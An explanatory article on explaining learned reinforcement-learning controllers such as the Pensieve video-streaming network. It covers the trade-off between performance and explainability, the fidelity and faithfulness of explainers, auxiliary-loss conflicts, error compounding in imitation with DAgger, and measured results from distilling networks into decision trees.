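# Explaining a learned controller without changing it: the performance-explainability trade-off and the reuse of internal features

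## What is a learned controller, and what would it mean to explain one without changing it?

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures a system and acts on it. Examples include thermostats, cruise controls, and the part of a video player that picks the picture quality of the next few seconds. Engineers have traditionally written such programs as rules. A learned controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Training produces a large set of numerical weights, and inspecting them reveals almost nothing about why the network chose one action over another. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain these choices; *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in it.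 Some of the field's methods alter the controller or replace it with a more readable one. Others leave the network unchanged and study it, often through the features it formed during training.

### A controller for streaming video

Video streaming is a simple example. The server stores a video as chunks of about four seconds, each available at several bitrates. Before every download, the player picks a bitrate for the next chunk. A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture but a bigger file. The player keeps a buffer of video it has downloaded but not yet shown, and playback stalls if a download outlasts the buffer. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, trained a network called Pensieve to make this choice. Researchers still use their set-up; *ReForge* (2026), for example, takes its simulation constants from it.

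The state, s, is the information the network acts on. Pensieve's state consists of the throughput and download time of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at each bitrate, the buffer level, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate chosen. The action, a, is the bitrate of the next chunk. The policy, π, is the function from states to actions that the network computes. Pensieve's policy gives a probability for each available bitrate.

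The reward scores each chunk by its quality, minus a penalty for stalling and a penalty for changing quality:

rₜ = q(Rₜ) − μTₜ − |q(Rₜ) − q(Rₜ₋₁)|

Here Rₜ is the bitrate of chunk t, q converts bitrate into perceived quality, Tₜ is the stalling time in seconds and μ is the penalty per second of stalling. In the simplest version Mao and colleagues used, quality equals the bitrate in megabits per second and μ is 4.3. Their test video came in six bitrates from 0.3 to 4.3 megabits per second, so one second of stalling cancels the quality score of a chunk at the highest bitrate.

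Suppose the last chunk played at 1.2. Staying at 1.2 without a stall earns 1.2. Moving up to 2.85 earns 2.85 minus a change penalty of 1.65, which is also 1.2. The step up brings no immediate gain at all, and any benefit has to come from later chunks, which start from the higher level. For that reason reinforcement learning optimises the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

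Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Pensieve's discount factor γ is 0.99, so the last chunk of a 48-chunk video still has about 62% of its full weight when the controller makes its first decision. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the expected return if the controller takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. It is also defined for counterfactual actions, which the controller could have taken but did not. In the example, Q(s, 2.85) and Q(s, 1.2) differ only because of what could happen later, which is better pictures if the connection holds or an empty buffer if it does not.

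None of this reasoning appears in the controller's output. During training, a second network estimates expected returns and helps correct the policy, but Mao and colleagues needed only the policy network after training. A deployed Pensieve returns a bitrate without indicating whether a low choice reflects a likely stall or a pattern left over from training.

### Encoder, head and frozen weights

Many explanation methods treat the controller as a single unit and imitate its outputs with a simpler model. Methods that reuse the features inside the network start instead by cutting it in two. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the policy network ends in a linear layer, which lets them write it as

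π(s) = W·φ(s) + b

The encoder is everything before that last layer. It turns the state into the embedding φ(s), a vector of internal activations. The head is the last layer. It has weights W and offsets b, and it turns the embedding into an action or a score for each possible action. Pensieve's last hidden layer has 128 neurons, so its embedding has 128 numbers. To choose among six bitrates, the head multiplies the embedding by a 6 × 128 matrix of weights, adds six offsets, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The encoder does nearly all the processing of the raw measurements.

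A network, or a part of one, is frozen if its weights stay fixed while something else trains on top of it. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023) starts with a trained controller, collects its actions, and fits a new final stage that compares the current situation with example situations chosen by people. Training updates only the new stage's parameters, so the encoder stays frozen. The finished system can still act differently from the original because the new stage picks the actions. Freezing preserves behaviour only if it covers every part of the network on the path from state to action.

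### Five degrees of intervention

Methods for explaining a controller differ in how far they reach into it. From least to most:

1. Query the controller from outside. The analyst feeds it states and records its actions. LIME and SHAP, two common tools, make many small changes to one input and fit a simple model to the responses, as Patel, Han and colleagues describe in *Agua* (2025).
2. Read its embeddings. The analyst also records φ(s) and trains a separate explainer on it, which requires access to the network's internals. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, use embeddings in this way to predict what an action will lead to.
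3. Replace only the head. The encoder stays frozen, and a new, readable head chooses the actions. Such a system is a wrapper.
4. Retrain the controller with an added explanation objective. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two errors, one for control and one for explanation, and every weight may move.
5. Replace the controller with a readable model, such as a short list of rules. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) takes this route for chemical plants, many of which already run on hand-written recipes: learning adjusts the numbers in the recipe, and the recipe stays legible.

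Querying a controller or reading its embeddings cannot alter its behaviour, because neither changes the weights or comes between the network and the system it controls. A new head, however, changes the behaviour in every state where it selects a different action from the old one. Retraining can change actions in any state, including those it was not meant to affect, because all inputs share the same weights. A readable replacement is a different controller, so it resembles the original only as far as its design or training makes it.

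How much an explanation changes the controller depends on how the explanatory model is used, not on its form. A decision tree that imitates Pensieve is an outside explanation while engineers only read it, but it replaces Pensieve once it starts picking bitrates.

### Replacement or explanation

The two uses call for different standards of success, and researchers have often mixed them up. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, takes up an argument that Zhi-Hua Zhou made in 2004 about extracting rules from neural networks. When a network is wrong on an input, a readable model of it can either copy the error, which improves its match to the network, or give the right answer, which improves its accuracy. In control there is usually no list of right answers, so Bewley replaces accuracy with expected return, and the conflict remains.

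Suppose a streaming controller has a flaw that makes it drop to the lowest bitrate whenever the buffer is completely full. A readable replacement should omit this flaw, since the operator will judge the replacement by how well the video plays, but an explanation has to reproduce it, since the operator wants to use the explanation to find such flaws. Bewley accordingly considers it an actively bad result if a model built to explain a controller outperforms that controller, because the improvement may hide the controller's limitations.

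A close match does not guarantee good control either. Bewley cites experiments in which decision trees imitated car-driving policies. The largest trees agreed with the original policy on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found something similar outside control, in tasks that involve predicting a number. Linear models closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted the true values less accurately than the network did, and in some cases less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

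Bewley sees no coherent halfway point between the two aims. The wrapper chooses the actions, so it should be judged first on how well it performs, even though reusing the old encoder makes it look like a halfway point.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely an explainer's predictions match the quantity it approximates, usually the controller's outputs. When the controller chooses from a fixed list of actions, the usual measure, used in *ReShap* (2026), is the percentage of states in which the readable model and the controller choose the same action. For continuous outputs, such as a steering angle, researchers measure the distance between the two models' outputs.

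A fidelity score means little unless we know which states it was measured on. A model that agrees with Pensieve 95% of the time differs from it on two or three chunks of a 48-chunk video. If the buffer runs dangerously low in 2% of states, a model could be wrong in all of them and still score 98%. Bewley notes that fidelity can be tested on the states the controller visits, on those the readable model would visit if it were in control, or on states picked for their importance, and that the results will generally differ. In one experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), for example, a simple model matched its target markedly worse near the input it was supposed to explain than across the wider neighbourhood.

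Faithfulness is the stricter property. An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the controller's choice. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They warn that an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, and that this may be the worst case because a convinced reader has no reason to check it.

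A surrogate, a simpler model trained to copy the controller's outputs, can also have high fidelity but low faithfulness. On most connections, throughput falls and the buffer drains at the same time. If the controller responds to throughput and the surrogate responds to the buffer, they will choose the same bitrates nearly all the time. An engineer who reads the surrogate will wrongly conclude that the buffer drives the controller's decisions. The error becomes visible only when throughput collapses while the buffer is still full. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) treats this as a critical failure for language models, since two models can agree on outputs while relying on different parts of the input. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption that would rule this out, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Anyone who offers a fidelity score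 as proof of faithfulness relies on that assumption.

The literature uses "faithfulness" loosely. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the original's as "output faithfulness". There is also no single accepted test of faithfulness in the strict sense. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure tests whether the inputs that an explanation names are enough to sustain the output on their own, and another tests whether deleting them weakens the output. If either the buffer or the throughput alone would be enough to produce a low bitrate, an explanation that names only the buffer does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

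### Why operators want explanations and refuse worse control

*eXplainable Artificial Intelligence for RL-based Networking Solutions* (2025) attributes the limited use of machine learning in communication networks mainly to a lack of explainability, which makes operators distrust it. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls the same problem the main bottleneck to real-world use, and names self-driving cars and electric power dispatch as areas that need both explanations and high performance. These claims are judgements by people who work on explanation, not counts of deployments that operators rejected.

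In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) searched for realistic conditions in which learned controllers perform badly even though good performance is possible. They found cases where Pensieve and two other controllers fell 43–64% short of achievable performance. Average scores hide such cases, and an operator who cannot see why the controller acts as it does is unlikely to anticipate them. Changing the controller is also risky. When Hè and colleagues retrained Sage, which sets the sending rate of network connections, on difficult conditions, it recovered only part of the lost throughput there and became worse on normal traffic.

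Small performance gains also matter to operators. *Towards User-level QoE* (2025) reports a ten-day trial on a commercial video platform in which a system that tunes streaming to each viewer raised bitrate by about 0.1% and cut stalling time by about 1.3%. Its developers considered this a success because the platform has 30 million daily users. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a learned controller for industrial compressed air used about 4% less energy than the installed one. A readable substitute that lost these gains would remove the reason for installing a learned controller. The *CrystalBox* paper states that controllers in its field "cannot tolerate performance degradation".

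The trade-off between performance and explainability follows from these two demands. A network trained only for return may form any internal features and combine them in any way. Requiring that people can also read it, through a limit on its form or a second training goal, rules out or penalises some policies, and the best policy may be among them. If it is, making the controller readable lowers its return. An explainer that reads a fully frozen controller avoids this loss because it leaves the policy unchanged. However, the explainer may be wrong about the controller, and the controller's performance will not reveal the error.

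## Why can making a controller more explainable make it perform worse?

Making a controller more explainable can reduce its performance by limiting its form, adding a second training goal, or replacing it with a readable copy whose small mistakes may lead to large ones. Each of these changes can happen without the others.

### Restricting the form of the model

There is no agreed definition of a readable model, so *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) assumes only that someone can sort models into readable and unreadable ones, for instance by capping the depth of a decision tree. A learner then picks the model with the fewest training errors, either from the full class or from the readable part of it. The analysis covers binary classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to a controller if lost return replaces misclassified inputs.

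They split the error of a learned model into two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a different model because it happens to fit the finite set of training examples. Every readable model also belongs to the full class, so allowing only readable models never lowers the approximation error. It often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit noise. Requiring readability reduces performance only when it raises the approximation error by more than it lowers the estimation error.

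The invented numbers below show how the amount of data can reverse the result.

| Data | Class | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Flexible | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Little | Readable | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Much | Flexible | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Much | Readable | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.043 |

With little data, the readable class performs better because the flexible one overfits. More data reduce the estimation errors of both classes but not their approximation errors, and the readable class ends up with about twice the error of the flexible one.

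The flexible class can start to outperform the readable one with fewer examples than its size suggests. The standard bound on estimation error is proportional to √(C/m), where m is the number of examples and C is the capacity of the class, roughly how many different patterns it can fit. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a faster bound, proportional to C/m, may hold when the class contains a nearly perfect model. Suppose a flexible class has capacity 1,000 and contains such a model, while a readable class has capacity 10 and does not. With a million examples, and ignoring constants, the bounds are 0.001 for the flexible class and about 0.003 for the readable one.

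A lasting drop in performance also requires that no readable model perform nearly as well as the best one. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, considers the set of all models whose loss is within some small margin of the lowest achievable loss. If at least one of them is readable, requiring readability raises the loss by no more than that margin. Models that perform about equally well can differ a great deal in form, so it would be a mistake to assume a drop in performance before looking for a readable model in this set.

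A networking controller trained in simulation may get plenty of practice on easy decisions but little on hard ones. The simulator can generate as many decisions as the engineer wants, but it replays recorded network conditions, and most recordings are easy. Patel and colleagues examined recordings from a public streaming platform and found that most had an average throughput well above the bitrate of the highest-quality video. For hard decisions, the controller could therefore be in the data-poor half of the table, where a simpler model might do better.

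Restriction can also slow learning even when it leaves the approximation error unchanged. Dziugaite and colleagues borrow a textbook example, a yes-or-no rule made of three lists of conditions, which answers yes if every condition on at least one list holds. A person can read such a rule, but no efficient algorithm can reliably learn a good rule in that form unless two classes of computational problems that most theorists believe to be different are the same. An algorithm can efficiently learn an equivalent rule written as one long list of requirements, each met when at least one of three conditions holds. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 64,000 possible requirements, so this version may be far too long to read.

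### Training for two goals at once

Engineers can leave the form of the network alone and add an explanation goal to its training. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, describe the general arrangement, in which a main task and an auxiliary task share some weights and each has further weights of its own. In a controller the shared weights, θ, are those of the encoder. Training minimises

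L_RL + λL_exp

Here L_RL is the control loss, which falls as the controller's actions bring more reward, L_exp is the explainer's prediction error, and λ is the weight on explanation. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest as the weights change. If g_RL and g_exp are the two gradients with respect to θ, a training step of size η changes the shared weights by

Δθ = −η(g_RL + λg_exp)

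For a small step, the change in the control loss is approximately the product of its gradient and the change in the weights:

ΔL_RL ≈ g_RL·Δθ = −η(‖g_RL‖² + λ g_RL·g_exp)

The term ‖g_RL‖² is the progress that control would make by itself. The other term is the explainer's effect, which speeds up that progress when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that their product is positive, and slows it down when they point in opposing directions.

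Suppose the control loss has gradient g_RL = (1, 0) and the explanation loss has gradient g_exp = (−3, 1), so their dot product is −3. If the explanation loss has weight λ and the learning rate is η, one gradient step on the combined loss changes the control loss by −η(1 − 3λ), to first order. At λ = 0.5, the control loss rises by 0.5η and the controller gets worse. At λ = 0.01, the control loss falls by 0.97η, which is 97% of the improvement it would get without the explanation loss. The break-even weight is λ = 1/3.

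A small weight λ on the auxiliary loss reduces the conflict but does not remove it, because training ends where the combined loss is lowest, which is usually not where the control loss is lowest. Du and colleagues give an example with a single parameter θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². If training starts at θ = −20, the auxiliary task helps at first, because both losses fall as θ increases. By θ = 5 it hinders, because increasing θ still lowers the main loss but now raises the auxiliary loss. The combined loss is lowest at θ = 10/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.5 this is θ = 6.67, where the main loss is about 11, and for λ = 0.01 it is θ = 9.90, where the main loss is about 0.01.

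Patel and colleagues tested joint training while developing CrystalBox, which predicts the future reward from an action separately for each part of the reward. They used Aurora, a congestion-control network that sets the sending rate of an internet connection and earns reward for high throughput, low delay and few lost packets. They trained Aurora and the predictor together, keeping Aurora's other training settings the same, and varied the weight on the predictor's loss from 0.01 to 0.5 of the controller's. At the low end of this range, the controller performed almost as well as one trained without a predictor, but the predictor was poor. Raising the weight to the high end made the controller worse without improving the predictor.

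Gradient conflict alone does not explain the result at the high end. If the two goals had simply competed, the extra weight on prediction should have improved the predictor. Patel and colleagues suggest that the predictor's target is hard to learn. The future reward that follows an action varies widely with network conditions, so the predictor needs many examples. That reward also depends on what the controller does next, and because the controller's policy keeps changing during training, examples gathered under an earlier policy go out of date. This is a hypothesis about one controller in one task, and better-chosen training settings might have made the result less severe.

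The trade-off was milder in an experiment with small grid worlds. In *Interpretable by Design*, Zakershahrak (2025) trained a network to move through a grid and to answer questions about it, such as which squares it could reach within a given number of moves. The average return was 0.89 for a network trained only for control and 0.82 for one trained for both goals, while the overlap between predicted and true sets of reachable squares rose from 0.72 to 0.97. A third network, trained only on questions, had an average return of 0.31. Zakershahrak takes this as a sign that knowledge and control need different internal features, but a network never trained on reward would be expected to act badly anyway, so the drop from 0.89 to 0.82 is more informative.

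Unlike Aurora's predictor, this one became much more accurate under joint training. The squares an agent can reach depend on the grid, not its policy, so the correct answers stayed the same throughout training. The result fits the moving-target hypothesis, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

Adding a training objective sometimes improves control. In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 60 grid-world tasks that give a reward only at the end of a successful episode. They gave the agent an extra head that describes its situation in a few templated sentences, covering its position, goal, current subgoal, what it is carrying, and whether its last action brought it closer to the goal. The description loss and the control loss had equal weight in training. This agent did better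 than an otherwise identical one without the head on all 15 tasks of medium difficulty and on 40% of the hard ones. The two did equally well on the easy tasks, and neither could solve the hardest.

The formula for ΔL_RL suggests why. An agent that almost never receives a reward has a control gradient close to zero, so the explainer has little progress to disturb, and the description gives the encoder something to learn from. However, the benefit may have come from extra information rather than readability, because the simulator supplied the correct descriptions, including a goal and subgoals that the agent never sees. The content of the descriptions also mattered, since agents that described only the goal and subgoal did badly on a task where the full description worked. A streaming or congestion controller receives an informative reward at every step, which leaves less room for this kind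 of gain.

Other results also suggest that explanation and control goals do not generally conflict. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) reports little or no loss of task performance from a training term that makes a network focus its attention on fewer inputs. *ForkMerge* (2023) found that conflicting gradients were only weakly related to worse performance on the main task. A conflicting gradient slows the fit to the training data, but it can also prevent overfitting. The formula above describes a single small step, and a step that raises the control loss now may still lead to better features later. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that there is no theoretical guarantee either way. An engineer who adds an explanation goal has to train the controller both with and without it to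 measure its effect on performance.

### Copies whose errors accumulate

Another way to get a readable controller is to train a simple model to imitate the network, then let the simple model choose the actions. Suppose it agrees with the network on 98% of steps. If its errors are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult situations, so more than 13% of runs may finish without an error, but the remaining runs then contain several errors each.

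Many deviations are harmless, but a wrong action can lead to more mistakes by changing the situations the controller faces next. Suppose a copy of Pensieve chooses too high a bitrate once. The buffer drains to a level that Pensieve rarely let it reach, and the copy, which learned from Pensieve's runs, has few examples of what to do there. It is therefore more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from its training examples.

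*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple way to see how much a copy's errors can compound. If ε is the chance of an error at each step, the first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In the worst case, the copy never recovers from that error. With an error rate of 2%, it is then lost for an average of about 57 of 100 steps, compared with two if it recovered at once from every error. Without recovery, the expected number of lost steps grows with the square of the run's length when the error rate is small. At an error rate of 0.1%, it is about 5 in a run of 100 steps and about 19 in a run of 200.

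Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a training method, DAgger, that reduces this problem. It works in rounds:

1. Run the original controller, record the states it visits and its actions, and train a copy on them.
2. Run the copy, and record the states that the copy visits.
3. Ask the original controller what it would have done in each of those states.
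4. Add these answers to the data, train a new copy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

The copy therefore trains on the situations its own mistakes produce. In one test, a copy learned to play the video game Super Mario Bros. from a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. With ordinary imitation, Mario got stuck against obstacles because the examples never showed him standing next to one, and more examples of the same kind did not help. With DAgger, the copy met those situations during training and learned to get free. In a racing game, more data again did not improve ordinary imitation, but after 15 rounds of DAgger the copy no longer fell off the track.

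How much DAgger helps depends on whether mistakes are reversible. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, ordinary imitation over T steps can add up to T²ε to the original controller's total penalty. For DAgger, the limit is roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the states the copy itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the original controller takes over straight afterwards. With T = 100, ε = 0.02 and u = 3, DAgger's limit is about 6. In streaming, a drained buffer may refill within a few chunks, so u is often small. For a car that has left the road, u may be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than that of ordinary imitation.

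A learned controller is a convenient teacher for DAgger because it can label any number of states. But DAgger cannot make the copy more expressive, so if a short decision tree cannot represent what the network does, ε stays above zero no matter how many rounds the engineer runs.

This limit matters for newer, more optimistic results. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary imitation can avoid quadratic growth in error if training penalises the copy according to the probability it gave to the correct action, and if the copy uses the same rule at every step. Their main analysis assumes that some model in the copy's class matches the original exactly. A class of short, readable models will seldom contain an exact match for a neural network. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, study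 the case where no model in the class matches. Some mistakes are then unavoidable, and the learner has to act in the system, or a simulation of it, to find out which ones are serious. Fidelity on recorded data doesn't show this, because it counts every disagreement equally. This may partly explain why, in the driving experiments that Bewley cites, the trees that agreed most with the original policy were not the best at avoiding crashes.

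The problem can be even worse when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or a sending rate. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a copy's error in use can exceed its error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even in stable systems, where disturbances die away. The result applies to smooth, deterministic copies trained only on recorded runs, such as a linear formula fitted to them. It does not cover decision trees, whose outputs jump between values, or methods such as DAgger, which try the copy out during training. This exponential growth disappears if the recorded runs are varied enough.

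### Blocking the explainer's gradients

An engineer can remove the conflict between two training goals by changing what the explainer's loss is able to reach. In joint training, L_exp affects the encoder because the embedding φ(s) depends on the encoder's weights. If the training program treats φ(s) as a fixed input when it computes the explainer's gradient, the explainer still learns from the embedding, but g_exp with respect to θ is zero. The update to the shared weights becomes

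Δθ = −ηg_RL

This is exactly the update the controller would have received without an explainer, for any value of λ and any step size. The controller therefore ends up with the same weights, provided that the two runs use the same random numbers and nothing else links the two losses. A common safeguard that shrinks all gradients together when their combined size is too large would link them.

As a compromise, Du and colleagues blocked the auxiliary gradient only when it opposed the main one. In one set of grid worlds, the auxiliary task was to imitate a teacher trained on slightly different rewards, whose advice was useful at first and misleading later. After 10,000 steps, training on reward alone gave a return slightly above 1, adding the imitation loss throughout gave about 1, and selective blocking gave about 3. When the teacher was perfect, however, selective blocking did worse than simple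 addition, because noisy gradients sometimes made good advice look harmful. Permanent blocking ensures that the explainer cannot disturb the controller, but it also prevents any such gain, including improvements like those Nasir and colleagues measured.

Blocking protects the controller, but the explainer still has to follow a changing policy if both train at the same time. Freezing the finished controller before training the explainer solves this problem too, because the behaviour to be predicted no longer changes. It also avoids the performance losses from restriction and accumulating error, because the original network keeps its form and still chooses the actions.

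Someone still has to collect data and train the explainer, which for CrystalBox takes a simulator and a stock of recorded network conditions. Producing an explanation also takes time. Patel and colleagues measured less than 10 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 50 to 250 milliseconds for methods that simulate possible futures on request. Both are short compared with the four seconds of video in a chunk. If a controller must react faster, it can act first and the explanation can come afterwards. Getting access to the embeddings may be harder, since an operator who bought the controller as a sealed product may see only its actions.

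## How large is the cost when it is measured, and can it be avoided?

Theory explains how making a controller readable can lower its return, but not how large the loss is. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that researchers often assume a loss without measuring one. For example, the US defence research agency DARPA illustrated a call for research on explainable AI with a chart showing accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units.

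### Rudin's two claims

Rudin first argues that accuracy and readability need not conflict, particularly when the inputs have a clear meaning, such as a person's age. On such data, simple models with carefully prepared inputs often do about as well as complex ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data. Rudin also cites a three-rule model, based on age and number of past crimes, that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by US courts that needs more than 130 inputs.

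The second claim is that a post-hoc explanation can never be fully faithful. If a simple model reproduced the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so an explainer that is simpler than its target must be wrong somewhere. Even an explainer that closely matches the original can identify the wrong cause. For example, if a re-arrest model uses only age and criminal record, its explainer could attribute the predictions to race, which correlates with both.

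This argument applies most strongly to surrogates, which stand in for the whole controller. An explainer can instead predict something narrower, such as how much stalling a given bitrate is likely to cause, and it can do so accurately without copying the policy. However, its accuracy isn't guaranteed, and it may still rely on information that the controller ignores.

The first claim is easier to test, but Rudin's examples can't test it for controllers because they involve one-off predictions, whereas a controller's actions change the situations that follow.

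### Small copies of trained networks

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) used imitation, including DAgger, to compress networks that others had trained on 16 tasks into about 40,000 smaller policies. About 35,000 of these were for classic control problems such as balancing a pole, 5,000 for simulated robots, and 400 for Atari video games. The Atari policies received the positions of objects on the screen instead of raw pixels.

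The copies took four forms:

- linear maps, which score each action by a weighted sum of the inputs;
- decision trees, which compare one input at a time with a threshold;
- oblique trees, which compare weighted sums of inputs with thresholds;
- very small neural networks.

Kohler and colleagues measured readability without human readers. They used the time a policy took to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of working the action out by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. Before measuring, they "unfolded" every policy, rewriting it as plain Python code that does one operation after another. Without this step, policies of the same form got almost the same score whatever their size.

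Running time and size can rank controllers differently for readability. A deep tree runs quickly because each decision follows a single branch, but it takes a long time to read in full. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by running time, but when measured by size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

The copies almost always matched the original networks on the classic control problems, but on average they fell short on the robot tasks and Atari games. Kohler and colleagues then picked the best policy of each form for each task and ran it for another 100 episodes. On Pong, a bat-and-ball game with 20 inputs, a decision tree gave the best balance of return and readability. On LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task with eight inputs, a small network gave the best balance. On Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs and 18 possible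 actions, no policy reached the pass mark.

More readable policies did not always earn a lower return. On LunarLander, readability could increase up to a point without reducing the return, and on Pong only policies above a minimum level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise, much as the smaller class of models did better in the theory when there was little data.

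Some of these results look better than they are because Kohler and colleagues lowered several pass marks that they considered too strict, and a policy can pass while performing far worse than the network it copies. The Seaquest result, by contrast, may understate what trees can do. The trees had at most 128 nodes and were trained only by imitation, so a larger tree or a different training method might still succeed.

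Running time and size also miss much of what makes a policy understandable. One of the linear policies drives an underpowered car up a hill. It computes three weighted sums of the car's position and speed and takes the action with the highest score. The policy does well on both measures, and anyone with a calculator can reproduce its choices, but the sums do not show that the car has to roll backwards first to gain momentum. Neither measure reflects whether the inputs mean anything to the reader. Unfolding also removes loops, even though loops can make code easier to follow. Kohler and colleagues checked their measures against earlier user studies, which had found trees easier to understand than equations, but did not test the measures on people.

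### Trees of different sizes

An engineer can also train a readable controller directly, without copying a network. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with trees called ICCTs. Each branching point compares one input with a threshold, and each leaf, the end of a branch, holds a short formula that sets the action. In one LunarLander tree, the main engine's setting is 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2 when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal speed is above −0.07 metres per second and the craft is rotating in the positive direction.

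Yes-or-no comparisons are hard to train because a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change the output, so there is no gradient to follow. ICCTs use these comparisons when they act but learn from the gradients of a smooth approximation. An older method trains a smooth tree and converts it to yes-or-no comparisons only at the end. One such tree performed well on LunarLander, with an average return of 289, but the conversion alone cut that to −127.

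Paleja and colleagues varied how many of the eight inputs each leaf formula could use but kept the number of leaves at eight. A return above 200 counts as a successful landing.

| Controller | Parameters | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, 1 input per leaf | 69 | 190 |
| Tree, 2 inputs per leaf | 101 | 258 |
| Tree, 3 inputs per leaf | 133 | 276 |
| Tree, all 8 inputs per leaf | 165 | 301 |
| Large neural network | 68,610 | 299 |

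The most readable of these trees scored 109 points less than the network, and allowing a second input per leaf recovered more than half of the difference. The tree that matched the network was the hardest of the four to read, because each leaf used all eight inputs for both engines. With two inputs per leaf, adding more leaves raised the score only slightly.

Paleja and colleagues report that their trees outperformed networks by up to 33% in simulated driving. That figure compares the best tree on a multi-lane ring road with the average of three networks, one of which had only 221 parameters and performed badly. The best tree beat the best network by about 3% on that road. In the other three driving tasks, the best tree matched the best network or came within 2% of it.

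A small difference in return can accompany a serious difference in behaviour. On a simulated stretch of a Michigan motorway, a four-leaf tree with one input per leaf earned about 6% less return than one with two inputs per leaf. Over ten test runs, the one-input tree attempted 30 unsafe lane changes, while the two-input tree attempted none.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, instead copied trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned the trees. Their method counts how often the controller visits each part of the tree, removes the least-visited parts, and runs the tree again. If the return has dropped too far, the method restores those parts and tries a smaller cut.

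Much of the loss occurred before any pruning. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the network's average return was 8,898 and the tree's was 5,023, a drop of 44%. Kohler and colleagues set their pass mark for the same task at 3,000, so this tree would have passed. On Walker2d, a walking robot, the return fell by 54%. On Swimmer, a simpler robot, there was no loss. In one version of LunarLander, the tree scored 233 and its teacher only 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher had overfitted, but it was also easy to beat because it failed to reach 200.

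Pruning did not reduce the return steadily. In LunarLander with continuous engine settings, the network scored 262 and the full tree 237. A tree with 126 leaves scored 164, but one with 32 leaves scored 206. The scores varied by roughly 100 points either way, so small differences between neighbouring sizes mean little.

The result for 32 leaves does fit with other evidence. Paleja and colleagues also trained 32-leaf trees with a fixed action at each leaf. One that copied a network using DAgger scored 185, and one that learned directly scored 192. The three trees came from different methods, and all scored 56 to 114 points below the networks in their own studies. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the form of the tree. The training method can widen the gap considerably, since a tree trained by ordinary imitation scored −286 even with 256 leaves.

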